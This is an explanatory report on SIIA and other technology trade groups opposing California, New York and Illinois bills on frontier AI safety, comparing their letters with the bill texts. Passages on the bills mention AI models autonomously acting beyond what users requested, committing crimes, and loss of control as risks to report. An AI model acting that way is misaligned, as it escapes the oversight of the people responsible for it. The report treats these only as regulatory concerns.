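# The Software &amp; Information Industry Association and other tech trade groups against state AI bills

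## SIIA and the trade groups it works with

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade association in Washington, D.C., for companies that sell software and digital content. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that would require developers of the most powerful AI models to prepare for disasters the models could contribute to. SIIA has opposed such bills, alone and in joint letters with other technology trade groups. There is also a campaign for a single federal law to replace the state ones.

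A few terms come up in all of these fights. A *frontier model* is one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The California, New York and Illinois laws define it mainly as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), which excludes nearly every software company. *Catastrophic risk*, in California's SB 53, means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. *Downstream misuse* is harm that someone other than the developer causes with a model or a product built on it. In a *third-party audit*, an independent body checks whether a developer meets its safety obligations. *Federal preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Trade groups argue for it by pointing to a *patchwork*, their word for differing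 state laws that apply to the same company.

### From floppy disks to AI bills

Ken Wasch founded SIIA's predecessor, the Software Publishers Association, in 1984 with 25 software firms, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Mr. Kenneth Wasch* (2011). The association became known for fighting piracy, especially through "Don't Copy That Floppy", a 1992 video mailed to schools on VHS tape. On January 1, 1999, it merged with the Information Industry Association, which represented information publishers, and took its present name. A year later it lost Microsoft, then its largest member, after siding against the company in the federal antitrust case.

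Wasch's biography put the membership at more than 600 companies in 2011. PLI's *Christopher Mohr*, a biography of the current president, puts it at over 400, in media, educational technology and software. Bethany Abbate, who works on AI policy for SIIA, told a group of state legislators in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* (2025) that the members range from startups to global enterprises in education technology, financial information, publishing and software development, and that some build AI. Very few companies in those trades train models using anywhere near 10^26 operations, so on a frontier-model bill SIIA speaks for the direct interest of only a handful of members. The rest have at most an indirect interest, in what happens to the models they buy and build on.

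Paul Lekas, senior vice president for global public policy, and Abbate, the manager for AI policy, usually speak for SIIA on AI. Lekas earlier worked on AI policy for the U.S. government. In March 2025 SIIA's *Advancing the information industry* also listed a manager for state policy, Abigail Wilson, who had previously led privacy and AI work at BSA, one of the allied groups. Lekas was the spokesman when SIIA joined the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up to work on safe AI. SIIA does not object to AI safety work itself, at least when it is federal and voluntary.

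Abbate's January 2025 testimony is a good guide to what SIIA asks of states. She wanted bills to focus on high-risk uses, follow NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk, and share definitions so that companies would not face a patchwork of laws. She also wanted some attention given to people who misuse AI tools to hurt consumers. The bills she was addressing dealt mostly with automated decisions about things like schooling, not frontier models, but two of her arguments apply easily to frontier models too. She argued that developers "often lack insight" into how others will use their technology, so duties to inform consumers should fall on the businesses that deploy it. She also argued that giving technical documents to third parties or a state attorney general puts trade secrets at risk. The first argument is much stronger for a hiring tool than for a frontier model, because some of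 the dangers that frontier bills address, such as a model helping with a weapon, depend on what the model can do, and the developer is best placed to test that.

### The allies

**BSA**, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. It is the most willing of the groups to support legal duties, though only ones it favours. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl* (2026), its policy director told Illinois senators that BSA supports mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. She opposed third-party audits, arguing that no professional body certifies AI auditors, standards are unfinished, and auditors would need access to confidential material. These are real difficulties, but impact assessments also have an obvious one, because companies write them about themselves.

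**TechNet** is a network of technology chief executives and senior executives. TechNet's *Our Story* advertises a "50-state advocacy program" and lists ten offices, including Sacramento and Chicago.

The **Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)**, founded in 1972, represents technology and communications firms. It runs a state policy centre and a litigation centre, which files briefs and challenges laws in court, often on First Amendment grounds.

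**NetChoice** represents online businesses and holds that the internet has done well under "light-touch regulation" (*About Us*). It sues states over laws it opposes and, with CCIA, sued Florida and Texas over their content-moderation laws. It is blunter about AI bills than SIIA is. When Connecticut took up a broad AI bill in March 2026, NetChoice (2026) testified that the state's consumer-protection and privacy statutes already covered the risks, and recommended passing only the bill's educational provisions.

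**Chamber of Progress** is the trade group with a partisan leaning. It describes itself as center-left, which gives it a hearing with Democratic legislators that a conventional business lobby might not get. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google employee, launched it in 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that it would also work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change.

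**The U.S. Chamber of Commerce** represents businesses in every industry. It tends to oppose new regulatory duties in any sector, and AI is one of many issues it works on.

### Counting signatures

How many independent opinions a letter from six trade groups represents depends partly on who funds the groups, and the companies publish a fair amount about that. The table draws on Meta's published 2025 list, Apple's *Public Policy Advocacy*, and Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which names the groups that get the largest contributions from Google's policy team. The last row comes from the member list in Pensyl's testimony.

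| Group | Google | Meta | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Yes | Yes, as a "third-party group" | Yes |
| CCIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetChoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TechNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chamber of Progress | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Yes | Yes | No |
| BSA | No | No | No |

(Apple takes part in some of the U.S. Chamber's programmes but has no say in its tax advocacy, as the company explained in its *Response to letter to Tim Cook on R&D expensing*.)

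The other large AI developers have fewer visible ties. OpenAI belongs to TechNet and, since July 2024, to BSA. BSA's chief executive said OpenAI would add "tremendous depth" to the group's advocacy (BSA 2024). Anthropic has also joined TechNet. In April 2025, the top legal officers of Amazon and Google both sat on TechNet's executive council. Microsoft belongs to BSA, and its *FY24 Trade Association Memberships* lists the U.S. Chamber.

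So if SIIA, CCIA, NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress all sign a letter, Google and Apple are behind all five signatures, and Meta is behind four. This overlap is larger on longer lists. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 backers of a federal plan by Senator Ted Cruz. Meta is one, and ten of the other 24, including SIIA, also appear on Meta's own list of groups it belongs to or works with. The overlap also appears in court filings. Johnson's *Affidavit of Service* (2026) records that CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and SIIA filed a joint brief in Apple's Supreme Court case against Epic Games in June 2026. Apple lists all four as organisations it belongs to.

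It would be a mistake to conclude that the five groups are one group with five letterheads. Google's list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, Access Now and Public Knowledge, none of which takes dictation from Google. Meta writes that it does not always agree with the organisations it joins. Chamber of Progress goes further, in the profile that National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* carries: its corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions. (That is a rule about procedure. A partner that dislikes a position can still stop paying, as Microsoft did with SIIA.)

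The overlap in membership makes the number of signatures on a letter a less reliable measure of how widely an industry objects. BSA's signature adds more than that of a fifth group with Google and Apple as members, because BSA represents 44 companies and none of them is Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon or Anthropic. SIIA's signature is harder to interpret. Its publishers and education companies are a separate constituency, but the signature alone doesn't show whether a textbook publisher cared about a frontier-model bill at all.

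Money tells a similar story. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) gives federal lobbying figures for April to June 2026:

| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
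| TechNet | $440,000 |
| NetChoice | $60,000 |

NetChoice spent about as much in three months as Meta did in a day. These figures exclude state lobbying, on which companies also spend heavily. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* reports about $9.66 million on government relations in the states and Washington, D.C., that year, compared with $17.73 million on federal lobbying. It also reports $50,000 to TechNet's political action committee in California and $5,000 to its counterpart in Illinois. Amazon writes that many of the organisations it supports "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company". A company can therefore let a trade group sign a letter against a safety bill if it does not want to sign in its own name.

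### How a trade group acts on a state bill

Trade groups usually start with testimony. When a committee holds a hearing, the group sends someone to speak, files a written statement, or does both. Testimony tends to be polite and detailed. Abbate, for example, called the model bill before her "a thoughtful approach" and then asked for narrower definitions, limits on the attorney general's power to demand data, and the removal of Connecticut's section on labelling AI-generated content.

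Next, or at the same time, the group takes a formal position. *Oppose* means that it wants the bill to fail. *Oppose unless amended* means that it will drop its opposition if the legislature makes specific changes. The second position is often milder, because it gives the bill's sponsor something to bargain with. But it amounts to full opposition if the group asks the sponsor to delete the main duty the bill would create. Telling the difference requires comparing the requested amendments with the bill's text as it stood at the time.

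CalMatters' *Software & Information Industry Association*, part of a database that takes positions from testimony and letters to committees, lists SIIA's positions on 16 California bills. The first ten, which include bills on surveillance pricing, antitrust, privacy and automated decisions, are all labeled "Against". The label does not show what SIIA would have accepted instead, a detail that public records often omit.

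A *coalition letter* states one position over several signatures. It takes little work from each signer, since one group can do the drafting, and it quickly shows a busy legislator who opposes the bill. Lobbyists then carry the message in person. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of corporate power, includes an advocate's description of the California Capitol in the last days of the 2025 session, with perhaps a hundred people lobbying on the floor, half of them there to defeat a single bill on automated decisions. The count comes from an opponent of the lobbyists on a hectic day and isn't reliable, but it gives some idea of the combined presence of company and trade-group lobbyists.

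Once a bill has passed or is about to, the trade groups turn to the governor. They may send a *veto request*, a letter asking the governor to refuse to sign. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill after agreeing with legislators on changes that they will pass the following year, so the groups can still use a letter to negotiate the text. An *op-ed*, a signed opinion article in a newspaper, can come at any stage and addresses both voters and the governor. NetChoice and CCIA can also sue after the governor signs a bill.

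The groups had four main state bills on frontier models to use these methods on.

| Bill | What it asks of frontier developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
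| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, reports of serious incidents | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; the legislature amended it in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Third-party audits | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

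## California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the time the bill passed in August, the legislature had replaced its central duty. Some of the trade groups' objections fit the March text much better than the August one, so it matters which version a letter addressed.

### What SB 1047 required

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version of the bill, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well as one. Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to kill many people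 with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A developer that could make the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. A developer that could not had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. It could then release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

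In the summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption that had grown out of this determination and adding third-party audits. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead centered on a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. The list of critical harms was much like the earlier list of hazardous capabilities. The bill now covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to publish a safety protocol (with redactions), report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

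### The letter of 26 March 2024

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) signed the main opposition letter, which CCIA (2024) published, on behalf of eight groups: CalChamber, SIIA, CCIA, TechNet, the Association of National Advertisers, the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, the Civil Justice Association of California and the Insights Association.

Their most serious charge was that the bill would accidentally ban frontier training. They argued that a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but the bill wouldn't let anyone train a model before showing that it was safe, which would leave developers in a "perpetual catch-22".

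The objection misdescribes how the bill worked. As the Judiciary Committee pointed out, the bill told developers to determine *whether* they could make a positive safety determination. Most developers probably could not do so before training, but they could go ahead anyway with the safeguards in place. Under the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the early determination was open to developers whose models would be weaker than one already known to be safe. The bill was far from a ban, but the objection has some merit. The same text barred developers from starting to train if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and developers can only estimate the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

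By 8 May the groups had dropped the catch-22 argument. Ten groups, now including the California Land Title Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, signed another letter, which SIIA (2024) posted. The bill had replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption", and the groups complained that only the name had changed.

The trade groups had a better case against the compute threshold. They argued that size is a poor measure of danger, since a small model can be riskier than a large one, and that any fixed number would be obsolete within a year. The counterargument is that a developer can calculate compute before training but can't yet measure danger. To address obsolescence, the bill also covered models that matched the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations, but the groups attacked that criterion as too vague. The final bill dropped it and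 had a state agency update the compute figure every year.

Open source was another point of contention. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to copy. The April text defined a "full shutdown" in a way that could include copies held by other people, which developers have no way to switch off. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controls. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published on the bill's campaign site, had argued that developers could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the most hazardous capabilities.

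The groups also called the penalties excessive. These included possible prosecution for perjury, deletion of the model, and fines of up to 10 percent of its development cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations. Later amendments replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance. They kept the same percentages for fines but applied them to the cost of computing power, and allowed the state to collect them from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

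Finally, the groups wanted California to defer to the federal government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the riskiest models to share their safety test results, and NIST was working on standards. Wiener answered that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### Three veto requests

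In August, trade groups sent Governor Gavin Newsom at least three letters asking for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) came before the final votes. NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter from eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also signed, came a day after the legislature passed the bill.

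| Date | Signers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | The bill is premature, duplicates federal work and would deter small businesses from using open-source AI |
| August | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, R Street Institute, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechFreedom | The bill regulates the development of models instead of their misuse, and the harms are theoretical |
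| 30 August | SIIA, CTA | Developers can't foresee all misuse, and the science of measuring risk is too young |

CCIA and TechNet, which had signed in March, signed none of these. The U.S. Chamber's letter was the mildest. It accepted a role for government regulation of AI and spent much of its space on small firms, nearly a third of which, by its own figures for California, already used AI to raise profits. (The bill put no duties on a firm for merely using a model. The Chamber's worry was that developers would stop releasing open ones.)

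The joint letter went furthest. Its signers acknowledged the amendments but argued that no amendment could fix a bill aimed at developers. They also made a new complaint about vagueness, that the $100 million threshold was unclear because cloud customers negotiate their own prices and the "average market price" is hard to know. The bill asked only for the developer's reasonable assessment of that price, so the uncertainty mattered mainly to a company very close to the threshold.

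SIIA's position was somewhere between the two. It called AI safety a critical issue and wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute to develop the standards first. A little earlier, in a statement by Paul Lekas, SIIA had recognised "positive changes" in the amended bill while asking legislators to pause it. In their letter to Newsom, SIIA and CTA did not mention those changes and warned that innovators would consider doing business elsewhere. However, the final bill defined developers by what they trained, not where they were based, so moving a company's head office would not obviously have helped it avoid the bill's requirements.

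### Did developers have to foresee every misuse?

SIIA and CTA wrote in their letter that the bill would require developers "to anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". In its summary of the letter, SIIA phrased this as "every possible misuse".

SB 1047's duty of care applied to harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It did not cover someone using a model to write scam emails and cheat a few hundred pensioners, although any developer could foresee that misuse.

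A model might help someone with a biological weapon. If it only repeated what an ordinary person could find elsewhere, the California Legislature had excluded the harm from the bill. If the model gave real help and many people died, the developer would still not be automatically liable. A court would consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. A company that had tested for this danger as carefully as its peers, but had missed an ingenious way around its safeguards, would have a decent defence.

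SIIA's claim was false as a description of the final bill, but a narrower objection holds up. The four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that did well on all of them could still lose. The list of critical harms ended with a catch-all for other grave harms of similar severity. A developer's tests also had to account for changes others might make to the model after training, including removing its safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for a model that someone else fine-tunes (trains further) for less than $10 million. On that reading, the developer of an open model would have to predict what strangers will do with weights that nobody can recall.

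SIIA was also right that methods for measuring these risks were immature, but negligence law usually applies even where such methods are immature. As the Judiciary Committee noted, California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Without SB 1047, a developer could still have to defend its level of care in court after a disaster, and the judge would have no statutory list of considerations as a guide.

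Despite the exaggeration, the disagreement over who should answer for downstream misuse is real. The March signers thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and the joint letter's signers likewise wanted laws that hold bad actors directly responsible. This approach is sensible for ordinary crime, and SB 1047 left the criminal's own liability intact. But it works badly for a mass killing, because the culprit may be dead, abroad or penniless, and no sentence undoes the harm. The developer can test the model beforehand and decide not to release it.

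The trade groups' better argument is that a developer may hold back models that would do far more good than harm if it is liable for other people's crimes but receives only part of the benefit from its models. How much this argument should count depends on how likely the disasters are.

Chamber of Progress told the Judiciary Committee in the spring that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction", and the joint letter's signers noted that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but it is weak evidence about the models the bill was meant for, which were more powerful than any yet built. The signers also cited research concluding that language models can't learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding is about models acting on their own and doesn't cover a person asking one for help with a weapon. The committee replied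 by quoting the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill and thought the risks were real.

Wiener responded to concerns about cost by saying that only a handful of developers would have any duties under the bill, and that he had modelled those duties on the industry's own best practices. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Some safety advocates thought the March version was too weak. The Future of Life Institute wanted independent audits because companies "should not be grading their own homework", and the final bill included such audits.

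### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message at length. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

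Both points resemble the March letter, which had said that size is not risk and that the state should regulate high-risk applications instead of the technology. On other points Newsom sided with Wiener. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber had wanted federal bodies to lead, but Newsom thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. In the extract he doesn't mention liability for downstream misuse, the objection SIIA had emphasized most.

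The overlap doesn't show that the letters persuaded Newsom. Members of California's congressional delegation had also urged him to veto the bill, and the argument about model size was common by then. It is also an odd argument for a veto, since legislators could widen a bill that misses dangerous small models, though the trade groups weren't asking for that in 2024.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. The bill imposed a duty to disclose instead of a duty of care. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results of their assessments when they release a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within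 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The legislature narrowed the bill again in September 2025 to address its opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee. It dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Chamber of Progress, CTA and BSA, which had written against an earlier version in August (BSA 2025), still opposed SB 53. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. The committee's analysis of 11 September, two days before the final vote, records no position from SIIA, though SIIA may have made its views known informally. By contrast, SIIA had opposed SB 1047 from the spring onwards.

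The joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet was more careful than the 2024 letters, but parts of it don't match the bill. The three groups objected to a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". Under the bill, $1 million was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. The penalty applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which it is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. The groups also wanted more flexibility on the 15-day reporting deadline because a developer may not have all the facts by then, but the bill already let developers amend a report later.

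The trade groups' main complaint about SB 53 was that its revenue threshold ignores small companies with dangerous models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The governor's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. But the trade groups overstated the gap, because a smaller company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations still had to report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model.

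Anthropic supported SB 53. It too would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" and that without the bill, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Senator Wiener's office similarly argued that the bill created a level playing field by making voluntary commitments mandatory. This is a good reason for the state to require what companies already do, because a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

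The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the bill became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047.

### Is catastrophic risk the wrong target?

In an October 2025 article that also proposed a federal law, SIIA called SB 53 a "vast improvement" but still objected to the threshold and to the danger to trade secrets. The trade-secret objection is hard to sustain in full. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and the incident reports they send to the state are exempt from public-records requests. The remaining risk is mostly that hackers could steal confidential files from state offices.

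SIIA's broader criticism was that a law focused on catastrophic risk gives false security because it leaves out other kinds of harm. Newsom had used almost the same phrase about SB 1047, but he meant that it covered too few models. SIIA's argument has some merit. A model can do a great deal of damage without contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, and voters who hear that California has regulated AI safety may assume that someone is dealing with fraud and biased decisions too.

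Safety advocates had answered much of this before the law passed. In a letter of 7 August, Encode (2025), the other sponsors and about thirty other organisations argued that the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was unclear but growing. Companies were managing these risks with no obligation to tell the public how, or to report serious incidents. The required reports would supply some of the missing evidence, so on this view uncertainty about catastrophes is a reason to require disclosure, especially if it places little burden on companies.

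In a second letter in September, Encode (2025) and a group of child-safety organisations made the bolder claim that SB 53 would help protect the millions of young people already using the most advanced models. They compared AI with social media, where legislators had learned too late what companies knew. This claim is less convincing, because the law's risk assessments cover catastrophes and its whistleblower protections cover catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself. Neither would be much help to an employee who found that a chatbot was making teenagers miserable.

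The simpler reply to SIIA is that a law against one danger doesn't stop a legislature from acting on others. California's legislature was considering many bills on everyday uses of AI and data, and SIIA opposed several of them. It may have had good objections to each, but opposing them makes it harder to read its complaint about catastrophic risk as a call to regulate everyday harms instead.

The concern about false security is more serious when applied to the outside checks that the legislature removed from SB 53. A company writes its own framework and reports on its own compliance, and after September 2025 the law no longer required an outsider to check. California addressed this gap with an audit law in 2026.

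## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

In March 2025, about six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in New York. The bill originally required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. New York's legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, and California's did the same with SB 53 a few months later. Illinois became the first state to enact such a requirement.

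### The letter of 12 May 2025

Eight organisations and one individual opposed the bill in a letter to New York's legislative leaders, which R Street Institute (2025) published as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*. The signatories were SIIA, Chamber of Progress, BSA, CCIA, NetChoice, Engine, which represents startups, the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed in a personal capacity.

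The signers wanted New York to target specific misuses of AI instead of regulating models before release. They objected to the annual audits, the burden on startups, the bill's reach beyond New York and, as in California, holding developers responsible for other people's misuse.

The signers pointed to the more than 2,000 AI startups in New York and warned that compliance would weigh most on "upstart model developers". But the March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still the current text on 12 May, placed nearly all its duties on developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A startup building a drug-discovery tool on someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill. A newcomer planning to pass the $100 million mark would have had to publish a safety protocol before training, but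 a company with that much to spend on computing could afford the legal work. The signers could fairly have claimed only that startups might get new models later or pay more for them.

They also wrote that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a developer could introduce a model or significantly update it. The bill contained no such step. A developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the attorney general and put safeguards in place. It then decided for itself whether releasing the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through crimes committed by a largely autonomous model. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules and seek an injunction.

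The signers correctly said that the bill tied fines to spending on computing power. They also said it tied fines to headcount, but the only per-employee penalty was up to $10,000 for each worker a developer retaliated against or silenced, and that money went to the worker.

The trade groups had a stronger case about the New York bill's reach, because the March text had no geographic limit. The legislature amended the bill on 3 and 9 June and passed it on 12 June, according to Open States. The June version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) met several of the groups' objections.

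| | Text on 12 May | Text that passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Required | Removed |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models; 15% for repeat violations | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| Contracts that shift liability for violations to users | Void | No such rule |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Included | Removed |
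| Reach | No geographic limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

The new $10 million maximum for a first violation helped only developers that had spent more than $200 million. For a company at the $100 million minimum, it was twice the old maximum of 5 percent, or $5 million. The new geographic limit excluded very little, because any model that New Yorkers can use operates partly in New York.

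### Four groups write to Hochul, or about her choice

Paul Lekas of SIIA acknowledged in an article on 11 June that the amendments had improved the bill but called its duties "literally impossible" to meet reliably. In July, SIIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill.

"Literally impossible" is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill called for "reasonable" protections and "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk, and a careful company can by definition take reasonable care, even if, as with SB 1047, a court might later disagree with its judgement. BSA, an ally of SIIA on the May letter, has since made much the same point about AI. Pensyl told Illinois senators in 2026 that a duty of care suits a fast-changing technology because it depends on whether a company took reasonable steps, given its role and resources. She was discussing AI that makes decisions about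 things like housing and jobs, where there is more experience of what counts as reasonable. SIIA could answer that frontier models are different, but that would be a reason to make the standards clearer and wouldn't prove that they are impossible to meet.

CCIA's objections depended heavily on a clause that was removed from the bill by 9 June. The clause would have voided contracts that shift liability to users. In a letter of 3 June, CCIA (2025) argued that this would cripple open-source AI, because open-source licences have always made users accept responsibility for what they do. The argument overstated the clause's reach, since it applied only to liability for violations of the act. On 17 June, CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill, still objecting that it would "ban standard safeguards" and eliminate developers' legal protections. But the bill that passed expressly allowed developers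 to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

NetChoice asked for a veto on the same day and added a constitutional argument. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, argued that making developers describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment. He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court ruled for NetChoice that California could not simply treat a duty to report on a website's potential harms as a regulation of conduct. The argument has some basis, because a safety protocol does contain a company's opinions about what its models might do. But much of a protocol is a factual account of the company's tests and security, which is closer to the disclosures many regulated industries make. The decision also came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California but not New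 York.

BSA was milder in its statement of 13 June. It called the RAISE Act's aims worthwhile and did not ask for a veto, but it thought the reporting scheme vague and feared that published protocols would give "a roadmap for bad actors" (BSA 2025). Developers could redact whatever was necessary to protect public safety, so the protocols would help bad actors mainly if developers redacted badly. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a reportable incident could be a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and models that work as agents constantly do small things nobody asked for. The bill counted such behaviour only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but a developer would have had 72 hours to decide whether it did.

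### The sponsors, the safety groups and the parents

In August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, which is tied to the EU's AI Act. Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that if companies could accept safeguards in Europe, it was "always a lie" that New York's were impossible or bad for business.

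The comparison is effective against SIIA's claim of impossibility. It is less effective against NetChoice, because Hedger had already named Europe as the example to avoid, arguing that its rules had held back technology and growth. A company may sign a code to keep selling in Europe and still think the rules do harm. Agreeing to a voluntary code also does not mean accepting fines of up to $30 million from a state attorney general.

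Encode published a point-by-point reply to the industry. It answered the charge that the risks were speculative by quoting OpenAI, which had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It answered the charge of vagueness by noting that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date and that industry would oppose those too. Both replies are good, but Encode understated the bill by writing that it "only" required developers to report on how they tested for severe risks. The version that passed also required developers to put safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

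In December a group of New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as it had passed. In their letter, which Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, they accused large AI companies of lobbying aggressively against basic safety rules, and of working to weaken the bill while claiming to support safety standards at international summits. The charge of hypocrisy is fair against any company that did both, but it doesn't show whether the bill was well written. The parents also misread an important provision. They believed the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that encourages minors to harm themselves, but such harm would not meet the bill's definition of critical harm.

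The parents also mentioned a campaign by an AI industry super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates. One such committee, Leading the Future, tried to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Their campaign was separate from the trade groups' letters.

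### What Hochul signed

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in 2026. The text she signed still defined large developers by their spending on computing power, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The agreed changes replaced that definition with a test of annual revenue above $500 million, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

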